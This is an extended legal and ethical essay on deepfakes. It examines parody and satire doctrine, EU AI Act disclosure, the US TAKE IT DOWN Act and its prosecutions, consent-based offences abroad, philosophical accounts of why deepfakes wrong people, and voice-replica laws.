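In November 1983 the pornographic magazine Hustler printed a mock advertisement for Campari. It copied a real campaign in which celebrities described their "first time" drinking the liqueur. The mock version paired the name and photograph of Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, with an invented interview about drunken incest with his mother. In small print at the bottom of the page, the magazine told readers not to take it seriously.

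Jerry Falwell sued *Hustler* over a parody advertisement about him. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the advertisement as describing actual events, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award without dissent. It held that to win damages for emotional distress over a caricature, a public figure must show that it contains a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

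Falwell argued that publishing something outrageous with intent to hurt him should be enough for liability. Chief Justice Rehnquist replied that political cartoonists often mean to hurt, and that a test of outrageousness would let jurors punish speech they found distasteful. Intent to hurt therefore doesn't defeat the defence in debate about public figures.

The ruling does not explain how to judge a parody that some people might believe, because the Court accepted the jury's finding that the advertisement was not believable. It also covers only public figures and officials, which leaves out most schoolteachers and neighbours.

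Labelling synthetic media as parody does not by itself decide whether the law protects it. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that the Constitution protects statements that nobody could reasonably read as fact, but refused to protect factual claims merely because the speaker calls them opinions. By the same reasoning, the word "parody" in tiny letters might not protect a convincing fake confession, though it would still be evidence of how viewers understood it.

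### A joke that fools some people

In 2016 Anthony Novak made a Facebook page that looked like the official page of the police department in Parma, Ohio, with the same profile picture. He advertised a "Pedophile Reform event" and posted a recruitment notice that encouraged minorities not to apply. The page was up for twelve hours and had about 100 followers. Eleven people called the police about it, and the calls took twelve minutes in all.

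The department posted a warning about the fake page. Novak copied the warning onto his own page and deleted comments pointing out that the page was fake, to "deepen his satire", as he put it. Police arrested him under a state law against using a computer to disrupt police work, and he spent four days in jail before a jury acquitted him.

Novak sued the officers and the city. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ended the case in their favour in *Novak v. City of Parma* (2022), but its 2019 ruling had set out a generous test for parody. The court held that the test is what a reasonable reader would think, not what the "most gullible person on Facebook" would. Even a hundred confused readers would not decide the question. A parodist also does not have to add a label, because good parody creates a moment of doubt before the reader sees the joke.

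By 2022 the court had more evidence and was less certain. Judge Amul Thapar called it "a difficult question" whether deleting the comments and copying the warning were protected speech, since impersonating the police is not protected. He did not answer it, because officers are immune from such suits if reasonable officials could disagree about the law. He also doubted that the page justified prosecuting its creator.

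Most callers doubted that the police meant what the posts said, but they were confused and wondered whether someone had hacked the real page. A reader can recognise a statement as absurd and still be wrong about where it came from. The reasonable-reader test, which is whether a reasonable reader would think the posts stated actual facts, works better for absurd statements than for a copied profile picture.

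### A joke meant to fool everyone

Raphael Golb's father, a professor in Chicago, disagreed with most scholars about who wrote the Dead Sea Scrolls. Golb created email accounts in the names of rival scholars to support his father. He posed as Lawrence Schiffman, a professor at New York University, in emails to Schiffman's students, colleagues and dean that appeared to admit plagiarism and begged them to keep it quiet. A jury convicted Golb of criminal impersonation and forgery, among other offences.

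In *People v Golb* (2014), the New York Court of Appeals narrowed the state's law against impersonating another person with intent to "injure". The court held that the injury must be substantial, though harm to reputation is enough. It found that Golb's emails were "more than a prank", but threw out the convictions for merely creating email accounts, which harmed nobody. Chief Judge Lippman, dissenting in part, thought that harm to reputation belonged in civil courts and that the law gave prosecutors too much power over speech.

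Golb then argued in the federal courts that the law would punish parody. In the Second Circuit's *Golb v. Attorney General of the State of New York* (2017), Judge Dennis Jacobs answered that "parody depends on somebody getting the joke". Some readers may miss the joke, but an author who intends to fool everyone is playing a prank or committing a hoax.

Golb's other emails show that liability depends heavily on the harm the writer intended. The court upheld five impersonation convictions, all for the Schiffman emails. It overturned four others because the jury might have convicted Golb for causing mere embarrassment. One of those four was for an email in another scholar's name that said a colleague had "put his foot in his mouth again". The court also held that New York's forgery law could not punish deception without harm, because the law would then cover novelists who use pen names.

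Novak and Golb are reasonably compatible. A parodist may fool some of the audience but may not set out to fool all of it. By that standard, the swimming-pool video was a joke at the birthday party and a hoax on the community page. But the Sixth Circuit's test concerns the reader, while Judge Jacobs's remark concerns the author, so they could give different results for a hoax that no sensible reader believes or a sincere joke that almost everyone believes.

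### Parody and satire in copyright

Deepfakes often borrow from films, songs and photographs, so the owner of the original may object even if nobody is deceived. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994) concerned 2 Live Crew's rap version of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman", which the group released after the publisher refused permission. The Court held that the rap version could be fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without a licence, and sent the case back to the lower courts for more evidence.

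The Court distinguished parody from satire by their targets. A parody comments on the work it copies and has to imitate that work to make its point. A satirist who copies a song to mock something else could have written a different song, so needs a further justification for copying it. A parody does not have to be tasteful or labelled, as long as people may reasonably perceive it as parody.

Ranking parody above satire is awkward for political deepfakes. A synthetic scene that mocks the clichés of a superhero film has a good claim to borrow from the film. A scene that borrows the same material to mock a senator's voting record has a weaker claim, although it contributes more to political debate. The distinction concerns the copied work and does not settle whether the senator has a complaint about the use of her face.

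European law limits the parody defence differently. In *Deckmyn v Vandersteen* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice considered a calendar that a Belgian far-right politician handed out in Ghent. Its cover imitated a comic-book cover in which a figure scatters coins to a crowd, but the figure was now the city's mayor, and some of the people picking up the coins wore veils or had dark skin. The comic's copyright owners objected, partly because of the discriminatory message.

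The court held that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and express humour or mockery. It need not comment on the work it copies, so the senator in the superhero film could qualify. But national judges must balance free expression against the owner's rights, including a legitimate interest in not having the work associated with a discriminatory message. The American test has no similar step, and *Hustler* protects speech that most people find repugnant.

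*Deckmyn* requires a parody to be noticeably different from the original work, a condition that could become harder for deepfakes to meet as the software improves. If someone copies a film scene exactly and swaps one face so well that viewers miss the change, a judge may doubt that the result is different enough.

### The EU's lighter disclosure rule

The AI Act does not exempt satire from disclosure. A professional who publishes a deepfake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, or a similar one, must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission reads "evidently" strictly and suggests three factors:

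1. **Style:** whether the item uses features typical of the genre, such as irony or exaggeration in satire.
2. **Setting:** whether people associate the platform, medium or place with satire, art or fiction.
3. **Expectations:** whether the audience expects invention, as it does in a cinema or a video game.

Content does not qualify if its nature may be unclear to its audience, or if it is recognisably only informative or commercial, such as a news report. An item that mixes information with humour or art counts as informative and needs the ordinary full label. A sketch show that used a realistic fake news bulletin to explain a real change in the tax rules would probably need that label for the bulletin.

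Publishers who rely on the lighter rule must still respect data protection, copyright and the rights of the people shown. The Commission's examples of qualifying works include films with younger-looking or deceased actors. It excludes a teleshopping video with synthetic customers and a video of realistic Holocaust scenes shared on social media.

The rule leaves little room for satire. A satirical item that nobody in the likely audience would take as authentic or truthful is not a deep fake under the Act and needs no disclosure. If some of that audience might be unsure, it needs the ordinary label. The lighter rule mainly helps works whose genre is obvious but whose images are lifelike, such as a television comedy with a convincing synthetic prime minister.

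| Law | Whose view counts | If the joke fools some people |
|---|---|---|
| American defamation and emotional distress (public figures) | A reasonable reader | Still protected |
| American copyright | Anyone who may reasonably perceive the parody | Makes little difference |
| EU copyright | The judge, who looks for humour and a noticeable difference from the original | Not part of the test |
| New York impersonation | The maker, who must have intended real harm | Allowed, but not a plan to fool everyone |
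| AI Act's lighter disclosure | The likely audience, including its more easily misled members | Ordinary label if the satire is unclear |

### How often people take satire for fact

For *Too many people think satirical news is real*, Garrett, Bond and Poulsen (2019) surveyed more than 800 Americans every two weeks about false political stories spreading on social media. The surveys covered 120 falsehoods, many from satirical websites. Of the 23 from the Babylon Bee, eight were rated definitely true by at least 15% of Republicans. The Onion's jokes fooled Democrats more often. Nearly one in eight Democrats was certain that an invented claim about Kellyanne Conway, then an adviser to President Trump, was true.

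These figures concern written claims. Participants judged statements based on the stories, without the website's name and design, so the survey measures what people believe when a joke is separated from its source, not how many would have missed the joke on the original page. American courts could treat 15% as the few who always miss the point, but under the Commission's approach that share would probably be enough to require a full label.

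Satirists resist labels on their work, but labels may be fairly effective. In *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods* (2019), Garrett and Poulsen compared several kinds of warning on false posts. A notice that the post came from a site describing itself as humour worked better than warnings from fact-checkers or other users. Such a notice identifies the kind of writing without accusing anybody of lying.

### How a clip loses its joke

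A title, account name or caption can show that a piece of synthetic media is a joke, but reposting can remove these without any editing. Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared Kohls's Harris video without its title in July 2024, adding only that it was amazing. Signs within the file, such as an absurd build-up, a punchline or closing credits, can also be lost when someone shares only a short clip.

Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, tested the effect of cutting the disclosure from a synthetic video. They used a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which a synthetic Barack Obama insults Donald Trump before the comedian Jordan Peele appears beside him and reveals that he is supplying the voice. The researchers showed 2,005 people in Britain either the whole video or a clip of 4 or 26 seconds that ended before the reveal.

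About half of the participants knew that Obama had not made the remark, a sixth believed that he had, and the rest were unsure. Cutting the video did not significantly increase the number who believed it, but it did increase uncertainty. About 36% of those who saw a short clip were unsure, compared with about 28% of those who saw the reveal. The insult was crude enough to seem unlikely from Obama, so a more plausible remark might have fooled more people.

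The AI Act does little about clips that are cut and reshared, because its disclosure duty doesn't cover unforeseeable reposts or private users. The Act also doesn't hold platforms responsible for clips they only carry, though the European Commission encourages them to preserve marks. Satirists can help keep a cut clip recognisable as a joke by putting something ridiculous in every shot, or by speaking a disclosure partway through, which is harder to remove than a title.

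### When satire is the excuse

*Just Joking!*, a report by the human rights organisation WITNESS in collaboration with the Co-Creation Studio at the MIT Open Documentary Lab, examines more than seventy deepfakes at the border between satire and deception. Some mock authoritarian leaders, and others bring victims of injustice back to the screen to demand action. In others, people use comedy as "both a sword and a shield", attacking marginalised groups and then denying responsibility.

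The report links the spread of such videos to easy-to-use apps. *Deepfake Tools of the Trade* (Ajder and Glick, 2021), an extract from the report, describes phone apps that make a portrait sing or put a user's face into an existing clip. People can use these apps without skill or much thought about the audience. The report's cases are a selection, so they cannot show how often satire is a pretext, but they are useful for testing the legal rules.

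Suppose a comedian releases a deadpan, lifelike video of a finance minister announcing a tax on garden sheds. It has no laughter or odd voice, because the humour depends on it looking ordinary. American law would probably protect it if a reasonable viewer would see the joke from the content or from the comedian's channel. The Sixth Circuit cited Benjamin Franklin's straight-faced 1784 proposal to wake Parisians with cannon fire so that they would save money on candles.

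The AI Act would probably require an ordinary label, because the video's nature is unclear to part of its audience. The heaviest disclosure requirement therefore applies to the satire that disclosure damages most. The Commission's choice is still defensible, since viewers in recent experiments often mistook generated video for real footage, and people scrolling a feed have only seconds to reflect. A video with no clue to the joke in its content, channel or caption is a hoax, whatever the comedian intended.

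A boy who circulates fake nude photographs of classmates may say that it was a joke and everyone knew they were fake. Even if this is true, it is a defence only against an accusation of deception, not against the girls' complaint that they never consented. *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* does not apply, because it protects caricatures of public figures in public debate.

Evidence from when the media was made or shared can help to separate real satire from an excuse invented later. WITNESS observes that people increasingly offer this excuse after a video has circulated and caused harm. Golb's emails in Schiffman's name looked less like satire because he was also writing to the university from another account, asking it to investigate the alleged plagiarism. A grader can look for similar conduct, such as a maker telling friends that a fake would get someone sacked. Deleting corrections is weaker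 evidence, since Novak had a plausible comic reason for doing so.

In January 2026 the White House's X account posted an altered photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer involved in a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. It showed her sobbing, whereas in a version already posted by Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, she looked composed. The Guardian reported that the White House answered questions about the picture by pointing to an official's post saying "the memes will continue".

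The picture fails the tests for parody. Nothing in it was exaggerated, and it appeared on an account that people use to learn what the government has done, so a reasonable viewer would think that Armstrong had cried. On the Commission's reasoning, the informative side of an arrest announcement would outweigh any humour. The public also has more reason to trust pictures from this account than from Novak's page, because the account is official and his page only looked official.

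In March 2025, the White House posted a cartoon of a weeping woman in handcuffs in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli. The image may be cruel, but few people would mistake it for a photograph.

Finding that the Armstrong picture is not parody would not in itself give Armstrong a legal remedy. A defamation claim would be weak because crying during an arrest is hardly disgraceful, and federal law generally bars defamation suits against the US government. The First Amendment protects citizens who mock officials, and although it was not designed to protect officials' mockery of citizens, it does not forbid it.

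### What courts have not settled

No court has set a limit on how many people a parody may fool. The Sixth Circuit said that a hundred confused readers would not decide whether a parody is protected, but that is easier to accept for a post with a million readers than for Novak's page, which had about a hundred followers.

It is also unclear whether a grader should judge the original clip or a cut copy. Judging the original is fair to the satirist but less useful to the people now watching the copy. A platform can judge both, leaving the original alone and labelling the copy, but a court deciding whether one person committed an offence must look at what that person posted and knew.

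When it presented the research, the MIT Open Documentary Lab also asked who is "fair game to mimic without consent". Under *Hustler*, a public figure's objection does not defeat a caricature that nobody believes, but the case gives much less guidance about a private person whose face a stranger uses for a joke.

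## Consent of the person depicted

The consent test applies even when every viewer knows that an item is fake and its maker says it was a joke. Legislators have applied it mainly to intimate deepfakes and to digital replicas, which are synthetic copies of a real person's voice or likeness that perform or speak in that person's place. Most people would not consent to a sexual deepfake of themselves at any price, but a singer may be glad to license a copy of her voice on the right terms.

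### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023 a student in Aledo, Texas, used software to make nude pictures of several classmates from ordinary photographs and posted them on Snapchat. The classmates' parents got little help from the school district or the sheriff, and Snapchat removed the pictures only months later, when US Senator Ted Cruz contacted the company. Cruz sponsored the bill that became the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act's main changes are to create new crimes for publishing intimate images and to require platforms to remove them.

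For a synthetic image of an adult, a prosecutor has to prove six things:

1. The defendant knowingly published the image through an online service.
2. The image is a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person.
3. That person did not consent to its publication.
4. That person had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting.
5. What the image depicts is not a matter of public concern.
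6. The defendant intended the publication to cause harm, or it did cause harm.

A digital forgery is an intimate image, wholly generated or altered from a genuine photograph, that meets the Act's reasonable-person test of realism. The person depicted can be identifiable by their face or by a smaller feature, such as a birthmark.

The Act requires consent to be affirmative, conscious and voluntary, so permission obtained by force, pressure or lies does not count. It also separates consent to making an image from consent to publishing it. A woman who lets her boyfriend generate a nude picture of her has not agreed to let him post it. Sending the picture to a friend does not give the friend permission to post it.

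The parallel offence for real photographs requires that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone took or obtained the picture. It doesn't use the word "consent". The privacy test makes no sense for a generated image, which records no private moment, so Congress made permission the test instead.

The fourth element can defeat a complaint even where consent is plainly missing. Kirkpatrick imagines someone who films a body double re-enacting, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor has already released, and then puts the actor's face on the double. The actor never agreed to this but did expose "what is depicted" in a commercial setting, so a defendant would have a good argument that the Act doesn't apply.

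Under the harm clause, whether the same act is an offence can depend on what happens after publication. Suppose a man posts a realistic nude of a former colleague on a forum because he finds her attractive, with no wish to hurt her. He has committed the offence if she finds out and suffers for it, but probably not if neither she nor anyone who knows her ever sees it.

When the person depicted is a minor, consent is irrelevant and harm alone is not enough. The defendant must have intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. If a boy posts a fake nude of a classmate and persuades a jury that he was only showing off the software, he can still be guilty if she is 18 and the image harms her, but he could have a defence to this charge if she is 17.

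Congress used the same wording for real photographs of minors, where the requirement makes sense because parents share pictures of babies in the bath, but fake nudes of teenagers have no such innocent use. The gap matters less for the worst images, because the Act leaves child sexual abuse material to other federal laws with heavier penalties.

The maximum prison terms are as follows.

| Conduct | Adult depicted | Minor depicted |
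|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Publishing a digital forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a digital forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

The law treats publishing a fake as seriously as publishing a real photograph, but it treats threatening to publish a fake less seriously than threatening to publish a real one. This difference is hard to justify on grounds of consent, since a blackmailer who uses fakes doesn't need to obtain a real photograph and can threaten anybody whose face is online. Courts must order offenders to pay restitution and to forfeit any proceeds and equipment.

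### Removal by platforms

Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to offer a way to request an image's removal. The depicted person, or someone authorised to act for them, signs a notice that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty also covers sites that regularly publish non-consensual images, but not email or broadband providers.

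The removal duty is broader than the crime. It has no harm clause, and it applies to "intimate visual depictions", a term with no realism requirement. The definition of a digital forgery treats computer-made pictures as one kind of intimate visual depiction, so platforms probably have to remove even a crude fake that could not support a prosecution. The broader scope suits a remedy meant to stop an image spreading, since the platform does not have to decide whether anyone should go to prison.

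The system's weakness is its treatment of mistaken or dishonest requests. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is immune from claims over the removal, while one that refuses a valid request risks FTC enforcement. The Act gives the person who posted the image no procedure for contesting the notice and sets no specific penalty for a false one. A platform with thousands of requests and two days to answer each has a strong incentive to remove images before checking whether the requests are valid. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious and gendered harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

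That description is too strong for a duty limited to nudity and sexual conduct, but the risk is real for lawful adult performers, sex educators and news photographs that contain nudity. A jealous former partner can sign a notice as easily as a victim can. Giving uploaders a short time to reply, while the image stays offline, would protect them with little harm to victims.

The FTC opened a complaints site when the duty took effect and has since sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which remove the clothes from people in photographs. The letters concern the absence of a removal process, not the tools themselves. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation but does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act yet.

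Victims cannot sue under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A 2022 federal law lets people sue over real intimate images, but *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, published by the National Association of Attorneys General, explains that it is unsettled whether that law covers fakes. A court could infer from the TAKE IT DOWN Act's separate offences for real images and fakes that Congress sees the two as different, or it could conclude that the 2022 law covers fakes because the newer Act defines them as a type of intimate visual depiction. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims of intimate deepfakes sue.

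### Prosecutions so far

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with real and generated nude images. He made a video showing one woman in sex acts with her father and sent it to her co-workers. He also threatened to circulate images of women unless their mothers sent him nude photographs of themselves.

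Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026, and *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports a sentence of 15 years. The length of the sentence is a poor guide to how seriously the Act treats deepfakes, because it also covered cyberstalking and obscene images of child abuse, and the single count under the Act could account for at most two of those years.

Beck reports in *Fake Images and Real Victims* that federal prosecutors in New York charged two more men in May 2026. One, a 51-year-old, allegedly posted generated videos of politicians, actresses and musicians on a page with at least 2.1 million visits. The other, a 20-year-old, allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women, some of whom he advertised as people he knew. One album allegedly used graduation pictures from a school yearbook.

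The government has also used the Act against websites. In June 2026 it seized two that displayed fakes of famous women, after a tip from Italian authorities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) announced two more seizures in October, over child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

Beck points out that these are the most prolific or persistent offenders, and doubts the Act will do much about a single fake made by a classmate or former boyfriend. Federal prosecutors rarely take such small cases in any field. The 48-hour removal rule is likely to matter more to most victims than the criminal offence.

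### Making an image without sharing it

The American offence requires publication, so a man who generates sexual images of a neighbour and keeps them on his laptop does not commit it. The law in England and Wales goes further, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, or to ask somebody else to create one. The offence came into force in early 2026. A defendant is not liable if he reasonably believed that the person consented or if he had a reasonable excuse, but the prosecutor doesn't have to prove harm, motive or sharing. A separate English offence covers sharing.

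Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, as amended in 2024, it is an offence to send sexual material that depicts, or appears to depict, an adult if the sender knows that the person does not consent, or is reckless about whether they do. The offence covers both genuine and synthetic material.

| Law | Conduct | Does the image have to look real? | Must the prosecutor prove intended or actual harm? | Maximum |
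|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | Publishing online | Yes, to a reasonable person | Yes, one or the other (adults) | 2 years |
| England and Wales, 2025 | Creating, or asking for creation | It must appear to be a photograph or film | No | Lower; only magistrates try it |
| Australia, 2024 | Sending | It must at least appear to depict the person | No | 6 years, or 7 if the sender also made it |

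The English offence comes closest to a pure consent test. It would cover Öhman's imagined case of an image that nobody can ever discover, although the police could not enforce it there. In practice it will mostly apply when investigators search a phone for another reason, or when the maker shows somebody the picture. It may be more useful against people who ask others to make fakes, because their messages can be used as evidence.

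Consent determines whether there was a crime, but not the sentence. IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) describes the first sentencing under the Australian law. The man had made and distributed explicit AI images of a teenage girl without her consent. The judge found "no malicious motive" and did not send him to prison, although the man's motive made no difference to the girl's lack of consent.

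### Why a consent offence asks about realism

The American and English offences both depend on whether the picture would fool anyone, which is odd if the wrong lies in using somebody's body without permission. The woman whose complaint led to Strahler's arrest could tell that some of his videos were fake. Beck writes that they looked glossy and mismatched, and that the body meant to be hers looked nothing like it. Strahler pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether a reasonable person would also have noticed. A defendant who goes to trial could defend himself by calling an expert to point out the flaws in the fake.

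One reason for requiring a fake to be realistic may be constitutional. The supreme courts of Vermont and Minnesota have upheld state laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, even under strict scrutiny, largely because those laws protect privacy. A fake reveals no private fact, but a realistic one does much the same damage as a real photograph, so a government that limits the offence to realistic fakes can rely on the reasoning in those cases. The limit also excludes rude cartoons from the offence.

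Legislators could remove the oddity with a narrower change, replacing "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" with a test of whether the item takes the form of a photograph or film of the person, as the English offence nearly does. The Act would then cover a clumsy face swap but not a caricature. It already requires that the depicted person be identifiable and excludes matters of public concern, which would protect most satirical drawings of politicians.

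### Why a label does not cure the wrong

In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) showed representative samples of Americans descriptions of deepfake videos and asked how wrong and harmful the videos were. Participants thought pornographic deepfakes made without consent were extremely harmful, and most wanted criminal punishment. They thought these videos were just as wrong when told that the maker had labelled them as fictional. They judged non-pornographic videos substantially less harshly when the videos were labelled or did not show disgraceful conduct such as drug use.

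This contrast is useful because the same people judged both kinds of video. They evidently thought that a label addresses the complaint that a video misleads people about what somebody did, but that sexual deepfakes are objectionable for a different reason.

Other surveys support this, though they did not test labels directly. Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *"Violation of my body"*, asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had made a deepfake of them. Respondents strongly opposed making the deepfake and opposed sharing it even more, particularly if it was sexual. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought out such material. Umbach and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Respondents generally considered making and sharing such images harmful. About 2.2% reported that someone had done this to them,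 and 1.8% admitted to doing it to someone else.

The prevalence figures are probably too low, since victims may not know they have been depicted and offenders have reason to lie. Umbach and colleagues also found victims and offenders in countries with specific laws, and took this as a sign that the laws do not deter. A single survey cannot show that, because nobody knows how many offenders there would have been without the laws.

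All three surveys record opinions about imagined or reported conduct, and none measured how a victim feels when she finds that her image carries a label. Real cases suggest that a label would do little for her. Strahler sent his video to a woman's co-workers. If every frame had been marked "AI-generated", they would have known that the event never happened, but they would still have watched the video, and she would still have had to work with them.

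### What exactly is wrong

Philosophers disagree about what makes a deepfake wrong, which affects what consent can be used to grade. The simplest account is that a deepfake is wrong when it causes harm. Kirkpatrick's list of harms includes blackmail, damage to careers and reputations, distress, and a general loss of trust in recordings. This account ranks cases well. For example, a video that gets a teacher fired is worse than one that embarrasses her for an afternoon. It also explains why a clearly labelled classroom demonstration of the technology may wrong nobody.

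The consent criterion does not easily explain what is wrong with an image that nobody can ever discover. Öhman explains the wrong through gender, arguing that pornographic deepfakes belong to a system that reduces women to sexual objects and that the private act gets its significance from that system. Kirkpatrick accepts that this explains how serious the practice is, but replies that such an image would also wrong a rich, heterosexual white man. If so, gender oppression makes the wrong worse but is not its source.

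De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not wrong in themselves. Whether one is wrong depends on whether the person would object to how it portrays them, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. These factors roughly match the criteria of consent, deception and intent. De Ruiter gives the first factor special importance because, unlike an ordinary lie, a deepfake uses data representing someone's face or voice to show them as they would not wish to appear.

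Story and Jenkins (2023) similarly hold that distributing such images violates a right against tampering with one's social identity, meaning how one appears to others and relates to them. They conclude that making a sexual deepfake and keeping it entirely private is not obviously wrong. Their view supports an offence that begins at distribution, as the American one does, rather than at creation, as the English one does.

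Kirkpatrick argues that the wrong is complete once the image exists, and illustrates this with a forged cheque. Suppose A owes B £50, and B steals A's chequebook, forges his signature and pays himself £50. A has lost only what he owed, but B has wronged him by taking a decision that was A's to make. Kirkpatrick sees the same wrong when a pornographic actor's scene is copied frame by frame. The copy reveals nothing new and shows nothing false about what the actor has done, so it is hard to explain what is wrong with it in terms of reputation or privacy. On Kirkpatrick's account, the copyist wrongs the actor by making the actor's body perform without the actor's authority.

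If the harm lies in using someone's face without permission, a disclaimer doesn't help, because admitting to a forgery doesn't give the forger permission. This would explain Kugler and Pace's finding that labels made little difference to how people judged sexual videos. It would not explain the large effect that labels had on judgments of other videos, since a labelled fake of someone giving a speech also uses a face without permission.

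An account this strong could condemn much harmless activity. Kirkpatrick considers a person who shows a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, a hobbyist who paints a celebrity and an animator who caricatures a politician, none of whom needs permission. Kirkpatrick explains that they depict someone, and a depiction is the artist's own interpretation, whereas a deepfake simulates the person by processing data from their face or voice to create a performance that appears to be theirs. Private fantasy is permissible because it produces nothing outside the mind.

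The distinction between depiction and simulation is weakest where it depends on the use of a machine. A skilled retoucher can spend many hours pasting a woman's face onto a naked body by hand. Kirkpatrick's reasoning about the artist's labour would seem to make the result a depiction, yet the woman has the same complaint as if an algorithm had made it. Kirkpatrick extends the account to secret filming and real intimate images on the ground that people are entitled to decide who sees their bodies. That principle also covers the retoucher, without relying on the idea of processing data.

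Satire raises the opposite problem. On this view, a drawn caricature of a prime minister needs no consent, but a synthetic prime minister in a television sketch does, because it is a simulation. Kirkpatrick claims only that deepfakes are wrong "in part" when they lack authority, which leaves room for the value of political comedy to outweigh the wrong. The account doesn't explain how to weigh the two. On its own, it would put the sketch and the sexual image in the same class, so telling them apart also requires the harm account.

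### Paying for a voice

For decades, state law in the US has given some people a right of publicity, which lets them stop others from commercially using their name, face or other identifying features without permission.

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency asked for Bette Midler to sing in a commercial, and her agent refused. The agency, which had permission to use the song, hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product is a wrong under California law. A jury awarded Midler $400,000. The commercial used no recording of her own voice, so the case closely resembles one involving a cloned voice.

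Kirkpatrick notes that *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), a later case about an imitation of the singer Tom Waits, concerned whether a performer's identity should be used to sell a product at all. Requiring consent protects a performer's right to refuse such use as well as to charge for it. But this right is usually tied to advertising and merchandise, and the *Midler* rule requires a famous voice, so neither would help a nurse whose former partner clones her voice to insult her relatives.

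*Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025) tested whether the right covers voices that are not famous. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr to clients who did not give their real names. According to their complaint, one client told Lehrman that the recordings were for academic research, and another told Sage that they were test scripts for radio advertisements. Lehrman later heard a voice like his own on a podcast. The actors allege that Lovo, which sells synthetic speech, cloned both their voices and offered the copies to its customers under invented names.

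A federal judge in New York dismissed the actors' trademark claims and much of their copyright claim, partly because copyright protects a recording but not the voice in it. He let them continue under New York's civil rights law, which forbids the commercial use of a living person's name, picture or voice without written consent, whether or not the person is famous. He held that a digital replica can count as the person's voice under this law. The ruling came before any trial and assumed the actors' allegations were true, so it establishes what they may try to prove.

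### Newer laws on replicas

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects any individual's voice, real or simulated, if listeners can readily attribute it to that person. Unlike the older right of publicity, it is not limited to advertising, so someone can be liable for publishing a cloned voice knowing that the person imitated has not authorised it. Some makers of cloning tools can also be liable.

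The NO FAKES Act, a bill, would create a similar right across the United States. It would let every person control highly realistic replicas of their voice or likeness, and require platforms to remove unauthorised ones after a notice. Senators from both parties published a draft in 2023, introduced the bill in 2024 and reintroduced it in April 2025. It will lapse if it does not pass both houses before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The 2023 draft expressly ruled out the defence that a disclaimer had identified the replica as unauthorised.

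The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, satire and parody. They do not apply to replicas that depict sexually explicit conduct, so a pornographic parody would need consent. The documentary exception also does not protect a replica that gives the false impression of being an authentic recording, so even a consent-based law like this one needs a test of what viewers would believe.

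In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending the country's copyright law to give everyone, not only performers, the right to object to the sharing of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice. Parody, satire and social criticism would be exempt, unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or important interests.

| Measure | After death | Parody and satire |
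|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | At least 10 years, longer if the heirs keep using the right | Exempt as far as the First Amendment protects them |
| NO FAKES bill | Up to 70 years, with renewals | Exempt unless sexually explicit |
| Denmark's 2025 proposal | 50 years | Exempt unless seriously harmful misinformation |

Placing the right in copyright law is practical because platforms already have procedures for copyright complaints. It is awkward in principle because copyright treats its subject as property that the owner can sell, and a person loses much more by selling the rights to her face than by selling the rights to a novel.

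### Consent given broadly or under pressure

Lehrman and Sage agreed to record their voices, and the dispute is about how far that agreement went. Many disputes over replicas will be similar, because performers sign contracts long before anyone knows what software will be able to do with the recordings. During the Hollywood strikes of 2023, the actors' union accused studios of wanting to scan background actors for a day's pay and reuse the scans indefinitely, which the studios denied. An actor who needs the day's pay can agree to such a clause without force or fraud, and a test that requires only a signature would count that as consent.

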